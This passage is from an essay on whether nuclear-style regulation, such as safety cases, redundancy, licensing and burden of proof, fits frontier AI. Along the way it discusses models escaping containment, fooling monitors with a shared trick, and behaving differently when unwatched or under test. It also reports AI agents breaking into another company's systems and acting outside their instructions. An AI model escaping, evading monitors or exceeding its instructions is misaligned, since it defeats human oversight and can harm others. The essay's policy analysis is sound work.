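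Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson on the two changes he considers urgent. He says AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and that before they build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Constantin (2026) quotes him on the first point in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

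His case for redundancy is convincing for human mistakes. In his example, an aircraft mechanic who slept badly checks the wrong box, and the airport's other checks catch the error. An AI company can similarly require two people to approve any change to a test environment, or give a separate team the power to cut the environment's network connection. Staff make mistakes whether or not anyone understands the model, and engineers in other industries know a lot about catching such mistakes.

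Redundancy gives less protection against a system that looks for a way out. Robinson acknowledged this in the WBOI interview. He said that if a model became better at escaping its container than people were at keeping it in, developers would have to rely on the model wanting to do the right thing, which is why he also asks for new science. Nuclear engineers have no expertise in this problem because reactors don't have goals.

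OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra supports the last claim. Under Robinson's proposal, though, such decisions would depend less on the judgment of a company competing with others.

### Safety cases

British nuclear regulation puts more of the work on the operator. Each site license has 36 standard conditions, one of which requires the operator to produce safety cases covering the plant from design to decommissioning. In a safety case, the operator makes a claim, such as that the core will stay cool after a pipe breaks, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. The operator must also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a precaution unless its cost would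 be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tries to find weaknesses in the safety case, and the operator reviews it about every ten years.

This seems to suit AI because a developer can use whatever argument and evidence it has, and doesn't have to follow rules written for water-cooled reactors. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, identify four arguments that an AI developer could make:

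- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The developer has to know that the model did its best on tests of ability.
- Safeguards would stop the model if it tried. The safeguards must not share a weakness that the model can exploit.
- The model could cause a catastrophe but won't. The developer has to predict behavior in situations it hasn't tested.
- A trustworthy AI adviser says that the model is safe. Somebody must first have shown that the adviser is trustworthy.

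The argument from inability is the easiest to support, and it was enough for early chat models. It gets harder to make as models improve, and OpenAI's agents have already shown that they can break into another company's systems.

The argument from safeguards depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a harmful plan takes three steps, the monitor catches 90 percent of such steps, and the developer stops the model the first time it is caught. If each step has a separate 1 in 10 chance of slipping through, the plan succeeds 1 time in 1,000. If the monitor instead misses 10 percent of steps because one model in ten knows a trick that always fools it, the plan succeeds 1 time in 10. A developer that measured only the average catch rate could not tell these situations apart.

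In September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying safety cases to training runs. A regulator would have to judge such a case before the model exists, so the developer could rely only on forecasts of the model's abilities, containment during training, and a commitment to stop and test the model along the way. The AEC issued construction permits with similar gaps in the evidence, but an AI system may start using tools during training, before anyone has filled those gaps.

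Safety cases can also become a formality. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the government, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish." Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and did not take the case seriously. Part of the remedy is a regulator with the skill and authority to reject weak arguments. At Sizewell B, experts accepted only a reliability claim for the software ten times weaker than the one the designers had planned. An AI regulator would need similar experts, most of whom work for the companies it would be judging.

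| Proposal | What it depends on most | What would still work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing agency | Known behavior, reliable tests and few developers | Suspending a company after a visible failure |
| Sunstein's commission | Few developers, and estimates of rare harms if rules must pass a cost-benefit test | Investigations, reports and rules against common harms |
| Victor's industry body | Few developers and a government ready to step in | Sharing lessons from minor failures |
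| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Systems that insiders can understand | Access to training data and internal use |
| White House accord | An agreed standard for auditors | Checking that companies follow their own procedures |
| Robinson's redundancy | Layers that fail independently | Catching staff mistakes |
| Safety cases | Reliable tests and independent safeguards | Making developers show where their argument is weak |

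### What critics of the comparison say

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, thinks AI companies have borrowed the wrong part of the nuclear example. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), she objected that comparisons with nuclear war rested on a "hypothetical and unproven" risk that the language models of the time would soon lead to human-level AI. The 2026 incidents weaken this objection, although they don't show that a system could threaten human survival. Her engineering criticism doesn't depend on this objection.

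In another 2023 paper, for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf argued that developers must define the conditions in which a system is meant to work before anyone can assess its risks. Makers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain, which might limit a car to certain roads, speeds and weather. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* similarly explains that engineers who build highly reliable machines know exactly what the machine should do, which situations it will face, and how it works. General-purpose AI is designed without a specific purpose, because its customers decide what to use it for.

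Under Khlaaf's approach, a developer could choose to supply one of the missing conditions, a defined use. It could offer a model for a stated purpose, such as summarizing medical records in a hospital, and produce evidence for that use. A regulator could then approve the model for that purpose, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug. This approval would not cover the underlying general-purpose model, which someone still has to train, store and protect from theft, and which its developer may use for research long before any hospital uses it.

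Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued in 2025 that early nuclear risk studies established thresholds society accepted, whereas AI companies and their allies have largely chosen their own. Sofia Guerra is a nuclear safety specialist who has co-written work with Khlaaf. In an interview quoted by the AI Now Institute, the research organization where Khlaaf works, Guerra says nuclear energy is "safe because we make it safe," through licensing and learning from failures. She is right that reactors didn't start out meeting the five conditions, but that doesn't establish that the same effort would succeed with AI.

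Other critics fear that a nuclear-style regulator would restrict AI too much. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an action until they know it is safe, for holding back civilian nuclear power. He calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. But regulation was only one reason American utilities stopped ordering reactors, and the AEC had approved plants quickly in the 1960s under the same licensing law. How restrictive licensing is depends on what evidence the regulator demands and how long the review takes.

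Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction." According to Tom's Hardware, he said that companies already face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do, and that labs would have to shut down if their experiments had become unsafe. Liability has the advantage that a court doesn't need to predict a failure to punish it, but liability deters large disasters less well. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $500 million a year. It would expect to save money by refusing a safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and removed the whole risk.

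In 1957 Congress required reactor owners to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which was then $60 million, and promised up to $500 million of government coverage. Since 1975, all reactor owners have had to help pay for a large accident at any plant. A similar rule for AI developers could give competing companies the shared interest that Victor's proposal needs, because an accident at one would cost the others money even if they gained its customers.

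Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the aim of making models safe before release. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on how someone uses it. A request for a persuasive email usually looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so they consider email filters and alert employees a better defense than having the model refuse. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. They also oppose restricting access to powerful models, partly because a few companies would then control them, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone at once.

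Resilience depends least on the five conditions because it doesn't rely on the developer's safeguards. Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's other recommendations, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would fit easily into Sunstein's commission. But their case assumes that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt and that people can keep systems under control. The July attack is some evidence against the second assumption, because hundreds of agents acted outside their instructions before their release. Resilience also doesn't help against a harm that nobody recovers from.

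### What the comparison is good for

Hatz reached a more favorable view after reviewing 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Critics usually point out that AI and nuclear technology are very different. Hatz replies that most uses of the comparison don't require them to be alike, and identifies three such uses:

- It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing competition between countries.
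- It offers warnings. For example, in 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it.
- It makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work.

The review covered only works that made recommendations for AI and engaged with a nuclear case, so it leans toward writers who found some use for the comparison. It also does not show whether the recommendations would work.

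The works on domestic safety regulation are newer and more optimistic, and they come closest to treating nuclear rules as a template. Some recommend a single outside agency with a clear mandate. Others would let private firms audit a company's management and security while a public body tested its most dangerous models. A paper by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues calls for "affirmative safety," under which developers must show that their work keeps certain risks below limits set in advance. Unlike the warnings and concepts, this recommendation works only if AI risks can be measured, as reactor risks can.

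### Who has to prove what

Under affirmative safety, a regulator would require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. If nobody can show this, either the developer may not release the system or the regulator has set the wrong requirement. The other proposals mostly do not address this problem.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks governments should define red lines that AI systems must never cross, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists make biological weapons. Developers would have to show with high confidence that their systems won't cross them. If a company says it doesn't understand its system well enough to do this, Russell considers that a reason not to release it, just as a regulator wouldn't excuse a reactor builder who couldn't explain why the plant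 was safe.

Red lines answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a developer would not have to show that a model is safe in every use. They also reduce the number of failures a regulator has to consider. But they don't make the evidence easier to obtain, because the tests would still have to resemble real use closely enough that the model didn't recognize them as tests.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has come close to conceding that the leading companies could not meet Russell's standard. In September 2026, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer," according to Outlook Business. His conclusion was milder than Russell's. He called for voluntary slowdowns and for shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI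 scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*.

The disagreement matters most when nobody knows the risk. Suppose, with made-up figures, that releasing a model now instead of a year later is worth $100 billion, and that the worst outcome would cost $10 trillion. The release is worthwhile if it raises the chance of that outcome by less than

$100 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1 percent.

The burden of proof wouldn't matter if everyone agreed that the added risk was 1 in 100,000, or that it was 1 in 5, but it decides the outcome when credible estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Russell would block the release until the developer showed that the risk was below 1 percent, while Huang's approach would allow the release until someone showed that the danger was real.

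Two considerations favor putting the burden of proof on the developer. First, the developer knows more about its system than anyone else and is best placed to learn more, so a rule should not reward it for staying ignorant. Second, a regulator that wrongly delays a model can approve it later, but nobody can recall published weights or undo a catastrophe. However, delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a medical discovery, and they are harder to identify. A strict rule in one country might also shift development to another.

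Reactor regulators never followed either rule strictly. In the dispute over emergency cooling, the AEC made some plants run at lower power rather than closing every plant or ignoring the problem. An AI regulator could similarly limit developers to what their evidence supported, first allowing a narrow use with tested limits, then wider access, and finally publication of the weights.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim. Even if nobody can predict the model's behavior, redundancy, inspection from inside, liability and the power to suspend a company can all reduce harm from failures that happen often enough to learn from. For a rare and irreversible disaster, the only substitute for knowledge in these proposals is for companies not to build the system, or not to give it enough access to do the damage. Regulators could impose this on a few developers of closed models, but they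 would need other governments to do the same, and they would have to act before anyone could download an equally capable model.
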